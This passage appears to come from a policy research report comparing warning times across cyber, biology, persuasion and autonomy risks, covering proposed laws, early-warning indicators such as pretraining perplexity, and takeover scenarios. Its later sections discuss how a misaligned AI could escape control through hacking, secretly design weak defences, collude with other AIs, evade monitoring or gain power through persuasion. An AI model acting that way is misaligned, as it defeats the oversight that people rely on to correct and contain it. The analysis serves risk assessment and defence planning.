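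The proposed powers are much wider than these examples. A regulator with the power to block dangerous models could act on a model's skill with pathogens as well as its skill at hacking. If Congress passed such a bill because of the break-in, a warning in cyber and autonomy would bring safeguards in biology. The bill might do less about persuasion, because regulators would first have to agree on what level of it is dangerous.

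None of the bills had become law by 4 December 2026. Any that fail to pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after enactment, though the power to issue emergency halting orders would start almost immediately. If the Act became law on 1 July 2027, the delayed parts would begin in January 2029, more than 29 months after OpenAI confirmed the break-in.

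The executive branch can act faster than a legislature. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. These auditors could apply lessons from one domain to another within months if their contracts let them examine all of a developer's safeguards. However, a later administration could drop the requirement more easily than it could repeal a law.

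### General and narrow rules

A general rule can protect a domain that has not yet had its own warning. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, covers help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks by models acting without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade control. But a law that covers a domain can still miss incidents in it. The Hugging Face break-in fell below SB 53's reporting threshold.

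A limit on general progress would affect the most domains. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI require companies to set and keep limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Halving that rate would double the warning interval in every domain where defences stayed the same, whereas a better filter for biological requests would not lengthen it for cyber. Limits on growth would also delay beneficial uses, and a company could meet them on a general index while one dangerous skill rose quickly.

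Narrow rules are easier to apply than general ones. A government can tell DNA suppliers which sequences to check and then inspect whether they do it. A tester gets much less guidance from a phrase like "unacceptably dangerous", and a general law would still need separate standards for hacking, pathogens and autonomous behaviour. Even with the power to order a shutdown, a government can't shut down downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

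A general power to act therefore works best when combined with specific tests for each domain. Standards for biology may come too late under a general law that defers them all, and narrow rules written after each incident may never cover biology.

### Telling transfer from coincidence

A safeguard that follows a warning may have been coming anyway. Let p₁ be the chance that people adopt it after the warning, and p₀ the chance that they would have adopted it without one. If they do adopt it, the share of the credit that belongs to the warning is:

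credit = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

If a biological safety law had a 20% chance of passing without a cyber incident and a 30% chance with one, a third of the credit for its passage would go to the incident. The break-in can't be credited with the drafting of the AI Kill Switch Act, because the draft already existed, but it could still be credited with much of the bill's passage if it passes.

Nobody can observe p₀ directly, but dates and records help in estimating it. The case for transfer is stronger if people designed the safeguard after the warning and their internal documents from the time give the warning as a reason. A speech by a bill's sponsor is weaker evidence, since politicians tend to attach recent news to bills they already supported. To count as transfer, the safeguard must also protect against something the original incident did not involve. OpenAI responded to the break-in by blocking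 its models from the live internet during tests, but this does not count because it repaired the weakness the break-in had exposed.

Comparing developers would be better still. Suppose UK AISI repeated its tests of biological safeguards at two similar developers, one whose agents had broken into another company and one with no such incident. If the expert time needed to get past the safeguards had risen from 7 hours to 20 at the first and from 7 to 18 at the second, only 2 of the 13 extra hours could be credited to the warning. A clean comparison would be hard to find, because Anthropic has disclosed intrusions of its own and every developer has read about OpenAI's.

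## Choosing one domain as an early indicator

A warning from an actual incident comes only after something has gone wrong. Governments and developers might gain time by watching one domain for signs that others are about to become dangerous. An indicator domain is one that people watch because they expect changes in it to come before danger elsewhere. A good one would pass four tests:

1. It moves before the other domains do.
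2. Changes in it predict changes in the others.
3. People can measure it cheaply and often.
4. Its lead exceeds the response time, R.

The lead is the time between an alarm in the indicator domain and the closing date in the protected domain. Suppose hacking scores reach an alarm level eight months before containment in biology fails. Biological safeguards that take twelve months to build would be four months late, however accurately hacking scores predict danger in biology. An indicator with an 18-month lead would be more useful for these safeguards, even if one alarm in three were false. The eight-month lead is still long enough for safeguards that take only weeks, such as restricting access to a model.

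Running a test and confirming its result takes up some of the warning time that an early indicator provides. Defenders can recover part of that time by lowering the alarm threshold, but an earlier alarm is weaker evidence that danger is close.

### Carnegie's list of tripwires

An early proposal came from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, listed six "tripwire capabilities", each of which would oblige a developer to have strong safeguards in place:

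- helping a non-expert make and release a chemical or biological weapon
- helping a state with moderate resources make far more destructive ones
- making professional persuasion much more cost-effective
- raising such a state's hacking to the level of the best intelligence services
- greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of software flaws
- automating or greatly accelerating AI research.

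Karnofsky looked for threats with a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion in damage, or a smaller but real chance of causing more than $100 billion. Most capabilities on the list are therefore dangerous in themselves rather than early signs of other dangers. But Karnofsky left some capabilities out because another seemed a good proxy for them. For example, AI research is a proxy for research in fields such as robotics and surveillance. Karnofsky expects AI to become capable of AI research first because developers want it for their own work, experiments give quick results and little of the work is physical. AI research is a less useful indicator for laboratory biology, which is slow and physical. An AI could become an excellent AI researcher well before it could guide a novice through growing a virus.

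Karnofsky pairs each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that evaluators could run in principle. For persuasion, they could compare an AI campaign with conventional methods on volunteers, which Karnofsky considers relatively cheap and quick. For biology, the ideal test would have novices make and release a real weapon, so evaluators would have to use harmless substitutes. Karnofsky presents the list as a sketch to provoke discussion. He is married to Anthropic's president and discloses a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

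### How the candidates compare

Software engineering is the easiest domain to measure. METR takes at least one to two weeks to test a model, running it about 1,000 times with six attempts at each task. But it can't test every model, and its May 2026 update included no time horizon for GPT-5.5, one of the two models behind that spring's jump in hacking skill.

Software and hacking skills have grown at similar speeds, doubling every 4.2 months in METR's results and every 4.7 months in AISI's. That suggests one could predict the other, but not that software skills advance first. If both reached dangerous levels at the same time, tracking software would give no advance warning. The rates may also be similar partly because METR's tasks include cybersecurity. The software trend changed little when hacking skills jumped. AISI calculated that adding Claude Mythos Preview to METR's data shortened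 the software doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4.0, though one model can't change a long trend much.

An advantage of using cyber as the indicator is that its incidents are visible, which may persuade people who would ignore a test score. Whether cyber moves first depends on whether one counts incidents or developers' protections. Criminals were visibly misusing AI for hacking by 2025, but Anthropic and OpenAI applied their strictest protections to biology seven to eleven months before applying them to cyber. Those decisions were precautionary and do not prove that biology was the more dangerous domain. Still, someone who had waited for a cyber threshold before protecting biology would have acted later than the developers did. Cyber incidents can also increase for reasons unrelated to biology, such as the release of a free attack tool.

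AI research ability could be the best early indicator, because AI that speeds up AI research would speed up progress in every other domain. But that speedup would also shorten the warning time. If progress became three times as fast, twelve months of warning would shrink to four.

The acceleration of AI R&D is also hard for outsiders to measure. METR examined Anthropic's internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence could also plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives Anthropic's own figures on how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and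 how it allocates computing power. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company.

Biology and persuasion are weaker candidates. The Active Site laboratory trial took more than a year, so the lead time could run out before a similar trial produced a result. Persuasion experiments are faster, but the largest one needed nearly 77,000 people, and targeted training can make a model more persuasive without making it better at anything else. Persuasion may be more useful as a sign of one danger in autonomy. Karnofsky suggests that unusually persuasive models would be a warning that a rogue AI could talk a developer's employees into bypassing safeguards.

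### Predicting specific skills from a general index

Defenders could watch a general index that combines many benchmarks instead of relying on one domain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, tested how well a general score predicts METR's time horizons. The general score explained 75% of the variation between models (R² = 0.753), compared with 62% for the median single benchmark. Its typical error was about half as large as the error from guessing the average horizon every time, while the median benchmark's was about three-fifths as large. A few benchmarks did better than the general score, but each shared at most 13 models with METR's data, so that may have been luck.

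This accuracy is useful, but it applies only to models' current abilities. The test compared general scores with the horizons of the same models, so it doesn't show that a rise in the index comes before a rise in anything else. Both measures also describe software-related skills more closely than they describe work with pathogens.

In one case, a general capabilities index may have given an early signal. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the general index to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon to October 2024. If those dates are right, the index sped up six months earlier. However, nobody could have known this in April 2024, because it takes several later models to establish a new slope, and much of the six months would have passed by then. The Rosetta Stone paper also found that a trend line fitted just before reasoning models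 arrived would have underestimated the models that followed, so a defender relying on it would have overestimated the time available as progress sped up.

### The proposal to pace development by perplexity

In late 2026, OpenAI proposed a different general measure, and wanted to use it to limit development as well as to track it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should share their models' perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. For each token in a text, the model gives a probability, p, to the token that actually comes next. Then:

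log-perplexity = average of −log p over all tokens

Pretraining loss measures a model's error in predicting text. A perfect predictor would score 0, and a model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69 (using natural logarithms). Developers calculate this loss after a model has learned to predict text and before reinforcement learning, so it could provide warning of a stronger model before the finished version exists.

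overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists Pachocki's figures, which are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be. That is a serious weakness in an indicator, because defenders need to know whether to prepare vaccines, patches or limits on agents.

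The early indicator could also give little warning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's figure fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old pace and less than five months at the new one. Even if everyone had treated the mathematical results as a warning, a safeguard that takes twelve months to prepare would probably not have been ready.

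Pachocki wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can monitor AI well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to the current monitoring method, which is to read a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, backed the idea on 30 November and called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

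Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The paper published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", but gave three objections to basing a limit on it, including that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. The table shows Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports them, with scores on a general capability index.

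| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher, which is more than a year and a half of progress at 14 points a year. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that OpenAI's perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. An alarm based on that perplexity would have missed the change in those years, when criminals began using AI agents for extortion and a state-sponsored group ran the largely automated GTG-1002 campaign.

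Kaplan also objects that developers can shift the number by changing how they train a model or format the test. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to any token containing a Z. Auditors would spot that trick easily, but they might have to read the training code and data to find subtler ones.

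Companies can also get different numbers without cheating. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models are equally uncertain about a passage, with a total −log p of 200. If one divides the passage into 200 tokens and the other into 250, they score 1.0 and 0.8 per token. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. Each company also currently tests on its own code, but Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could build a shared test fairly easily.

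Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Developers could also keep discovering better training methods while they waited. Larsen and colleagues warn that somebody could steal this unused progress, or that a company could catch up very quickly once the limit ended. They still support the proposal because it would slow development for a time and the companies could amend it later.

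These objections count more against a limit than against an alarm, because a company gains little by manipulating a number that has no consequences. But if an alarm obliged developers to delay a release, they would have much the same reason to manipulate the number as they would under a limit.

### How indicators fail

Indicators stop working when scores approach the maximum. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Anyone still relying on MMLU would think that progress had nearly stopped. Similarly, if AISI removed the token limit from its short hacking tasks, the newest models would succeed so often that it could not calculate a time horizon.

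Developers can also train for the tests. Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, which would make those models look closer to the best closed ones than they are. The effect on an indicator can be easy to miss. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a quality-adjusted price index for AI services. Removing benchmarks whose questions might have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of models, with a correlation of 0.998, but shifted the estimated price trend by 0.49 log points a year, compared with a measured fall of 0.73. A reliable ranking of models therefore doesn't guarantee a reliable estimate of how fast they are improving, which an early warning needs.

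An indicator can also fail if a developer leaves out the training data for one skill. Suppose regulators had used Moonshot's hacking test as an early indicator of biology risk, with a threshold of 85%. The version of Kimi K3.1 Pro trained on all the data scored 90.5% and would have passed the threshold. The released version, trained without the hacking data, scored 81% and would not have, although the two versions were probably about equally skilled in biology. Epoch AI also warns that specialised models may get a low general score while being very capable in their own field.

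### One indicator or a panel

Watching several indicators makes it less likely that one failure will hide a danger, but it can produce more false alarms. Suppose each of four indicators has a 60% chance of giving timely warning of a real danger and a 10% chance of a false alarm each year, and that their errors are independent. The overall chances of a timely warning and of a false alarm then depend on how many indicators must go off before anyone acts.

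| Rule for acting | Real dangers caught in time | Chance of a false alarm each year |
|---|---|---|
| One indicator alone | 60% | 10% |
| Any one of four | 97% | 34% |
| At least two of four | 82% | 5% |
| All four | 13% | 0.01% |

Acting on a warning from any one of the four indicators catches nearly every danger but produces a false alarm about every three years. If each false alarm delayed new models by three months, the delay would average about one month a year, compared with nine days for a single indicator. People might also stop taking the alarms seriously.

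Requiring two alarms looks better on both counts than relying on a single indicator, but the advantage depends on the indicators making independent errors. Indicators that all follow general ability will tend to be wrong together, and if they always agreed, four would be no better than one. The rule would also miss a danger in only one domain, such as a model with unusual skill in biology, and waiting for a second alarm uses up some of the warning time.

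Defenders could reduce these costs by responding in stages. The first alarm could start a more demanding test, and a second alarm or a bad test result could trigger the expensive safeguards. This fits Karnofsky's suggestion that evaluators use cheap tests to rule out models that would fail the hardest ones. In biology, defenders would have to start the demanding test at the first alarm, since a laboratory trial can take longer than the lead.

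Anthropic favours a panel of measures over perplexity alone. According to oaoage, the panel would cover general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures suit autonomy well, but none of them directly measures skill with pathogens or the power to persuade, so defenders in those domains would need to add their own tests.

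## Whether the first domain beyond containment decides the outcome

Defenders could lose containment in one domain while they still had months or years left in the others. If that first loss decided the outcome, only the earliest deadline would matter. Otherwise, each domain would keep its own deadline.

### Combining four warning intervals

The table gives invented dates for the four domains, in months from the first warning in any domain. The closing dates apply if nobody adds new safeguards. The last column applies if safeguards take nine months to build and defenders in each domain wait for a warning in that domain.

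| Domain | Opening date | Closing date | Warning interval | Safeguards ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 0 | 24 | 24 | Month 9 (15 months early) |
| Biology | 20 | 22 | 2 | Month 29 (7 months late) |
| Persuasion | 30 | 28 | −2 | Month 39 (11 months late) |
| Autonomy | 6 | 30 | 24 | Month 15 (15 months early) |

The mean warning interval of 12 months is longer than the nine months that safeguards take, but defenders would still be late in two of the four domains.

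Suppose now that the first closure decides everything. If people treat a warning in any domain as a reason to act in all of them, then:

combined interval = earliest closing date − earliest opening date

In the example, this is 22 − 0, or 22 months. Safeguards would be ready everywhere in month 9, 13 months before containment fails in biology. If people act only on warnings from the same domain, the interval that matters is the one that ends first. That is biology's, which lasts only two months.

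There is little clear evidence so far that a warning in one domain leads to safeguards in another, so 22 months is optimistic. But biological defenders could wait until month 13 to start work in response to the cyber warning and still finish by month 22.

Persuasion has the shortest warning interval in the table, but that interval ends six months after biology's. A government that ranked the domains by warning interval would defend against persuasion first and could miss the earlier deadline for biology.

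### How correlation moves the first closing date

In practice nobody knows the closing dates. Suppose that a forecaster's best estimate is the same for all four domains, with a standard deviation of 12 months for each. The first closure will probably come earlier than that estimate, just as the fastest of four runners usually beats the average time. If ρ is the correlation between any two closing dates and σ is the standard deviation, then:

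expected lead of the first closure over the mean = 1.03 × σ × √(1 − ρ)

This assumes that the dates follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and that every pair has the same correlation, from 0 to 1. The lowest of four independent normal values is, on average, 1.03 standard deviations below the mean. Correlation reduces the lead because anything that moves all four dates together, such as faster general progress, does not spread them apart.

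| Correlation between closing dates | First closure comes before the mean by | Average gap between first and second closures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 12.4 months | 8.8 months |
| 0.5 | 8.7 months | 6.2 months |
| 0.9 | 3.9 months | 2.8 months |

A defender who planned for the average date would be about a year late for the first closure if the dates were independent, but only about four months late at a correlation of 0.9. But when correlation is high, the second closure follows soon after the first. A defender who waited for the first closure and then spent nine months protecting the other domains would, on average, be slightly late for the second even if the dates were independent, and more than six months late at a correlation of 0.9.

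The true correlations probably differ between pairs of domains. The evidence for a shared cause is strongest for knowledge in cyber and biology, so those two closing dates may be closely linked to each other and less so to the date for autonomy. The normal distribution is also a simplification, because it makes very late dates look almost impossible, although defences in some domain might hold for decades. If the forecaster expects one domain to close several years before the others, correlation hardly matters, because that domain will almost always be first.

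### The argument from the first closure

The argument that the first closure decides the outcome has three steps:

1. The four domains have different closing dates.
2. Losing containment in one domain gives somebody decisive power, or disables people's response in the others.
3. The time left in the other domains therefore stops mattering.

The first step is hard to dispute, since the four dates are very unlikely to be the same. The argument depends almost entirely on the second step, which combines a claim about power with a claim about the ability to respond.

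The claim about power draws heavily on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Some of these skills can produce others, so a lead in one domain could become a lead in all of them. An AI that was very good at AI research might build itself the social skills it lacked, and one very good at hacking could steal money and computing power.

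But the first domain to close need not give anyone a superpower. Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, and a domain can close with much less skill than that. Criminals with an open-weight model could overwhelm the defences of hospitals and water companies without being better at hacking than all the world's governments and software companies put together.

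Greater intelligence may not bring proportionately more power either. The same guide quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who points out that our ancestors' brains grew much larger before humans appeared, without giving them anything like human power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence facing people to a person facing a mouse, and Davis asks whether an elephant facing a mouse might be a better comparison.

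In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018), the AI researcher Kaj Sotala argues that any one of several routes could lead to disaster, and that an AI could become dangerous long before it was superintelligent. Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018) names biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation as "crucial capabilities". How much skill an AI would need in one of them depends on the world's defences, so the idea is similar to that of a closing date.

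Sotala distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for one that is enough for "complete world domination", from a major strategic advantage, which is enough to threaten a global catastrophe with at least ten million deaths. An AI, or a person using one, could plausibly gain a major advantage by getting past the defences in one domain, but that would not settle who controls the world afterwards.

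A catastrophe could still make the next one worse. Sotala describes "global turbulence", in which institutions are under strain and people find it harder to coordinate and plan. In the four-domain example, suppose work on autonomy safeguards starts late, in month 20, and is due to finish in month 29, one month before containment fails. If a pandemic in month 22 delayed the work by three months, the safeguards would be two months late. The first closure would then affect the outcome by delaying work in another domain, though a defender with a larger margin would still have finished in time.

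Sotala (2016) concludes in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* that blocking one route is not enough, which is a good reason to guard all four domains. But it doesn't establish that the first route to open will lead to disaster, because a route that could cause one in some circumstances may not do so in those that arise.

### The point of no return

Daniel Kokotajlo makes the claim about disabling people's response most clearly in his essay *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. He argues that people should care about the point of no return, the day when those trying to reduce AI risk can no longer reduce it significantly. This could come years before an AI controls anything.

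In the four-domain example, slow engineering alone would put biology's point of no return in month 13, seven months before the first biological warning.

Kokotajlo's examples involve more than slow engineering. In one, a highly capable AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to make it safe, and other developers will soon build and release their own. In another, weaker AI systems are making so much money that political opposition prevents any slowdown. In the third, persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that governments can't take AI risk seriously, even though AI is not yet very capable outside persuasion.

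Only the third example begins with a loss in one of the four domains. The other two involve competition and money, and could happen while defences against hackers, pathogens and runaway agents still worked. The earliest closing date is therefore not always a safe deadline, because the chance to act may be gone before then.

Kokotajlo also accepts that people may lose influence gradually, over several years, and that this may already have begun. In that case, each closure would remove some of the remaining options but none would decide the outcome alone, and their order would matter less than their combined effect.

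### Whether one skill is enough

Michael Vermeer of RAND and two colleagues tried to work out how an AI could cause human extinction. As Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), they concluded that it would have to do four things: adopt extinction as an aim, gain control of the physical systems that could cause it, persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and keep going without human support. On this account, no single skill would be enough, because an AI that lacked any of the four would fail.

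Extinction is a very demanding test, however, because people could permanently lose control of their future while all of them were still alive. The Existential Risk Observatory also replied, in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, that an AI could acquire any missing abilities after people had lost control, since they would probably not regain it.

This is a strong reply for an AI that is already beyond human control, but it doesn't apply to the other ways of losing a domain. A terrorist group that releases a pathogen does not have unlimited time to learn everything else it would need to rule the survivors, because the police will be looking for the group and other people will be using AI too.

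Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, insist on separating severe harm from permanent harm. They divide the risk of a permanent loss into a part that passes through a catastrophe and a part that doesn't:

risk of permanent loss = C × (1 − Q) + G

C is the chance of a catastrophe, and Q is the chance of avoiding permanent loss if one happens. G is the chance of permanent loss without any such catastrophe, for example because people gradually hand over decisions until they can't take them back. Suppose a closure in biology gave a 50% chance of catastrophe, and people had a 90% chance of eventually recovering from it. The chance of permanent loss through catastrophe would then be 5%. Anyone who assumes that the first closure always decides the outcome implicitly sets C to 100% and Q to zero.

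Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate these chances, and a high Q can't be taken for granted. They warn that protections that look separate may fail together if they rely on the same communications or institutions. For example, three emergency systems that all use one telephone network provide less protection than they seem to.

### Defenders with AI of their own

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario. In its worse ending, a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone in 2030 with biological weapons. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario gives the attacker extraordinary technology while leaving everyone else's defences roughly unchanged. He thinks that victory through any of biology, hacking or persuasion is "far from a slam-dunk".

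For biology, Buterin suggests that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of four, rapid testing by three, and stronger immune defences by 1.5. If the effects multiply, the reduction is 18-fold. A carrier who would otherwise infect 15 people would then infect fewer than one on average, and the outbreak would die out. These are rough guesses, and installing the equipment in most of the world's buildings would be a huge task. But Buterin argues that anyone who expects the strongest AI to cover the land with factories by 2030 should also expect the second strongest to be able to install air filters.

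Buterin's defence works only if the attacking AI does not control the authorities responsible for physical security, cannot hack everyone's defences at once, and has not convinced people that they don't need to defend themselves. Biological defence therefore depends on cyber and persuasion. If containment in cyber failed in month 10 of the example instead of month 24, biology's closing date might also be earlier than month 22. Cyber defence depends less on biology, because a pathogen can't break into computers, although it could make the people who defend them ill.

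Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that a rival company with a trustworthy AI could prepare against any particular attack, but he doubts that such a rival would exist. Companies may have merged by then, and he expects the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to set a company back by more than three months. He thinks a six-month lead would probably be too much for the defenders to overcome.

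In the comments on that post, Tom Davidson replied that a six-month delay should matter little, because building physical infrastructure takes years, and so does an AI takeover. Abram Demski raised a problem that a smaller gap would not solve. People would be relying on the best AIs to design the defences, and if those AIs were all misaligned and working together, they could secretly design weak ones.

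Whether the first domain beyond containment decides the outcome depends largely on how suddenly AI improves. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a very advanced AI might dominate opponents who had only today's models, but not those whose models were slightly behind it. Theft narrows the gap, because developers can't currently stop a determined state from stealing their models. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin described the worst case as a "step function", in which whoever makes one great leap quickly finds all the others and takes over.

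The argument from the first closure is strongest in that case and weakest when several AIs of similar ability are in different hands. In cyber, open-weight models were recently 4 to 7 months behind closed ones. Kokotajlo worries about a lead of similar length, but in a period when AI is rapidly improving itself and six months would bring far more progress than it does now.

### Judging each domain

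Whether a closure decides the outcome depends on the domain and on whether people or the AI cause the harm. The judgements in the table are estimates.

| First domain to close | People misusing AI | AI acting against people's wishes |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Unlikely to decide | Could decide by helping the AI escape control |
| Biology | Unlikely to decide, but could kill millions | Unlikely while the AI depends on people |
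| Persuasion | Could decide if it entrenches those already in power | Plausibly decides |
| Autonomy | Decides only if the released agent can outgrow human control | Likely to decide if the AI can keep gaining power |

People can often repair the damage from a cyberattack by restoring files from backups and replacing machines, and they can run some equipment by hand. Criminals also have a reason to limit the damage, because they need victims who can still pay. A state might gain much more from hacking than a criminal would, but *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open research question whether cyberattacks would be enough for a decisive advantage.

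Hacking would give a misaligned AI things a criminal already has, including money and computers outside its developer's reach. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) describes a more direct danger, in which governments build fully autonomous agents to plan and carry out cyber operations and then lose control of them. The paper calls this a credible path to catastrophe. Its remedies include tougher infrastructure and non-digital backups, which would limit the damage but not remove the agent. For misalignment, the loss of containment in cyber matters most because it could make the warning interval for autonomy close sooner.

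**Biology.** A pandemic that people start with AI's help gives no AI any control, and gives those people no obvious way to govern afterwards. Vermeer calculates that even a pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and considers a few thousand enough for the species to recover. But survival of the species is a very low standard for success, and his team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably be designed to approach 100% lethality, with isolated communities as the main obstacle.

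A misaligned AI would usually defeat its own aims by killing most people while people still ran its power stations and chip factories. Buterin adds that an AI which already held a powerful position might not risk an attack that could partly fail. This would not deter a group that wanted only to kill. An AI that could run the economy without people would have much less to lose, but by then it would already have most of what it needed to escape human control. A misaligned AI might also threaten to release a pathogen without ever doing so, though it is hard to judge how much power that would give it.

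**Persuasion.** Using AI to win one election does not decide the future, because voters can usually change their minds at the next one. The danger is greater if a government or company can use AI to stop people from wanting a change, or from hearing the case for one. Current evidence is far from showing that AI can do this, since most of the effect of a persuasive conversation fades within months. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* leaves open whether persuasion alone could give a decisive advantage.

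A misaligned AI has a stronger reason to rely on persuasion because, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out, it would depend on human industry for energy and hardware. With superhuman persuasion, it could encourage people to build more data centres, weaken regulation and speed up robotics. According to the paper, this would probably work best where power is concentrated, presumably because the AI would have fewer people to convince.

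Damage to public judgement would also slow the response in the other domains. Buterin proposes giving people AI assistants loyal to them, starting with politicians, officials and programmers. Kokotajlo replies that in the worse ending of *AI 2027* nobody has worked out how to make an AI loyal to anyone. Both could be right, because assistants based on today's models might help against today's campaigns, yet be useless later if every advanced model shared the same hidden fault.

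For autonomy, the argument is nearly true by definition, because the closing date is when people can no longer contain an AI that acts on its own. Even so, an escaped agent might persist and cause damage for years without gaining much power, like a computer virus that nobody manages to eradicate. If somebody released such an agent on purpose, their motive would soon matter less than whether the agent could improve itself and gather resources.

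Sotala imagines a case in which several fairly weak AIs break away early, each expecting a stronger rival to act first. They do catastrophic damage before people contain them. In the discussion of Buterin's essay, Lukas Finnveden warned that several misaligned superintelligences might instead cooperate against humanity and divide the gains. The argument that the first domain beyond containment decides the outcome is therefore much stronger for a strong AI than for a weak one. If the AI can keep growing, it benefits from delay, and success in the other domains would give people little protection.

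### Which closing date to use

Given these judgements, the deadline for keeping control is the earliest closing date among the domains whose loss would decide the outcome. In the invented example, suppose that only persuasion and autonomy would be decisive for misalignment. The deadline is then month 28, when persuasion closes, rather than month 22, the earliest closing date of all four domains. If the loss of cyber in month 24 helped an AI escape and moved autonomy's closing date from month 30 to month 26, the deadline would be month 26.

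The domains may have no shared deadline for containing misuse, because people could fail to contain it in one domain, suffer badly and still recover. Each domain would then have its own deadline. In biology, missing that deadline could lead to a pandemic that killed millions of people without determining who controls AI.
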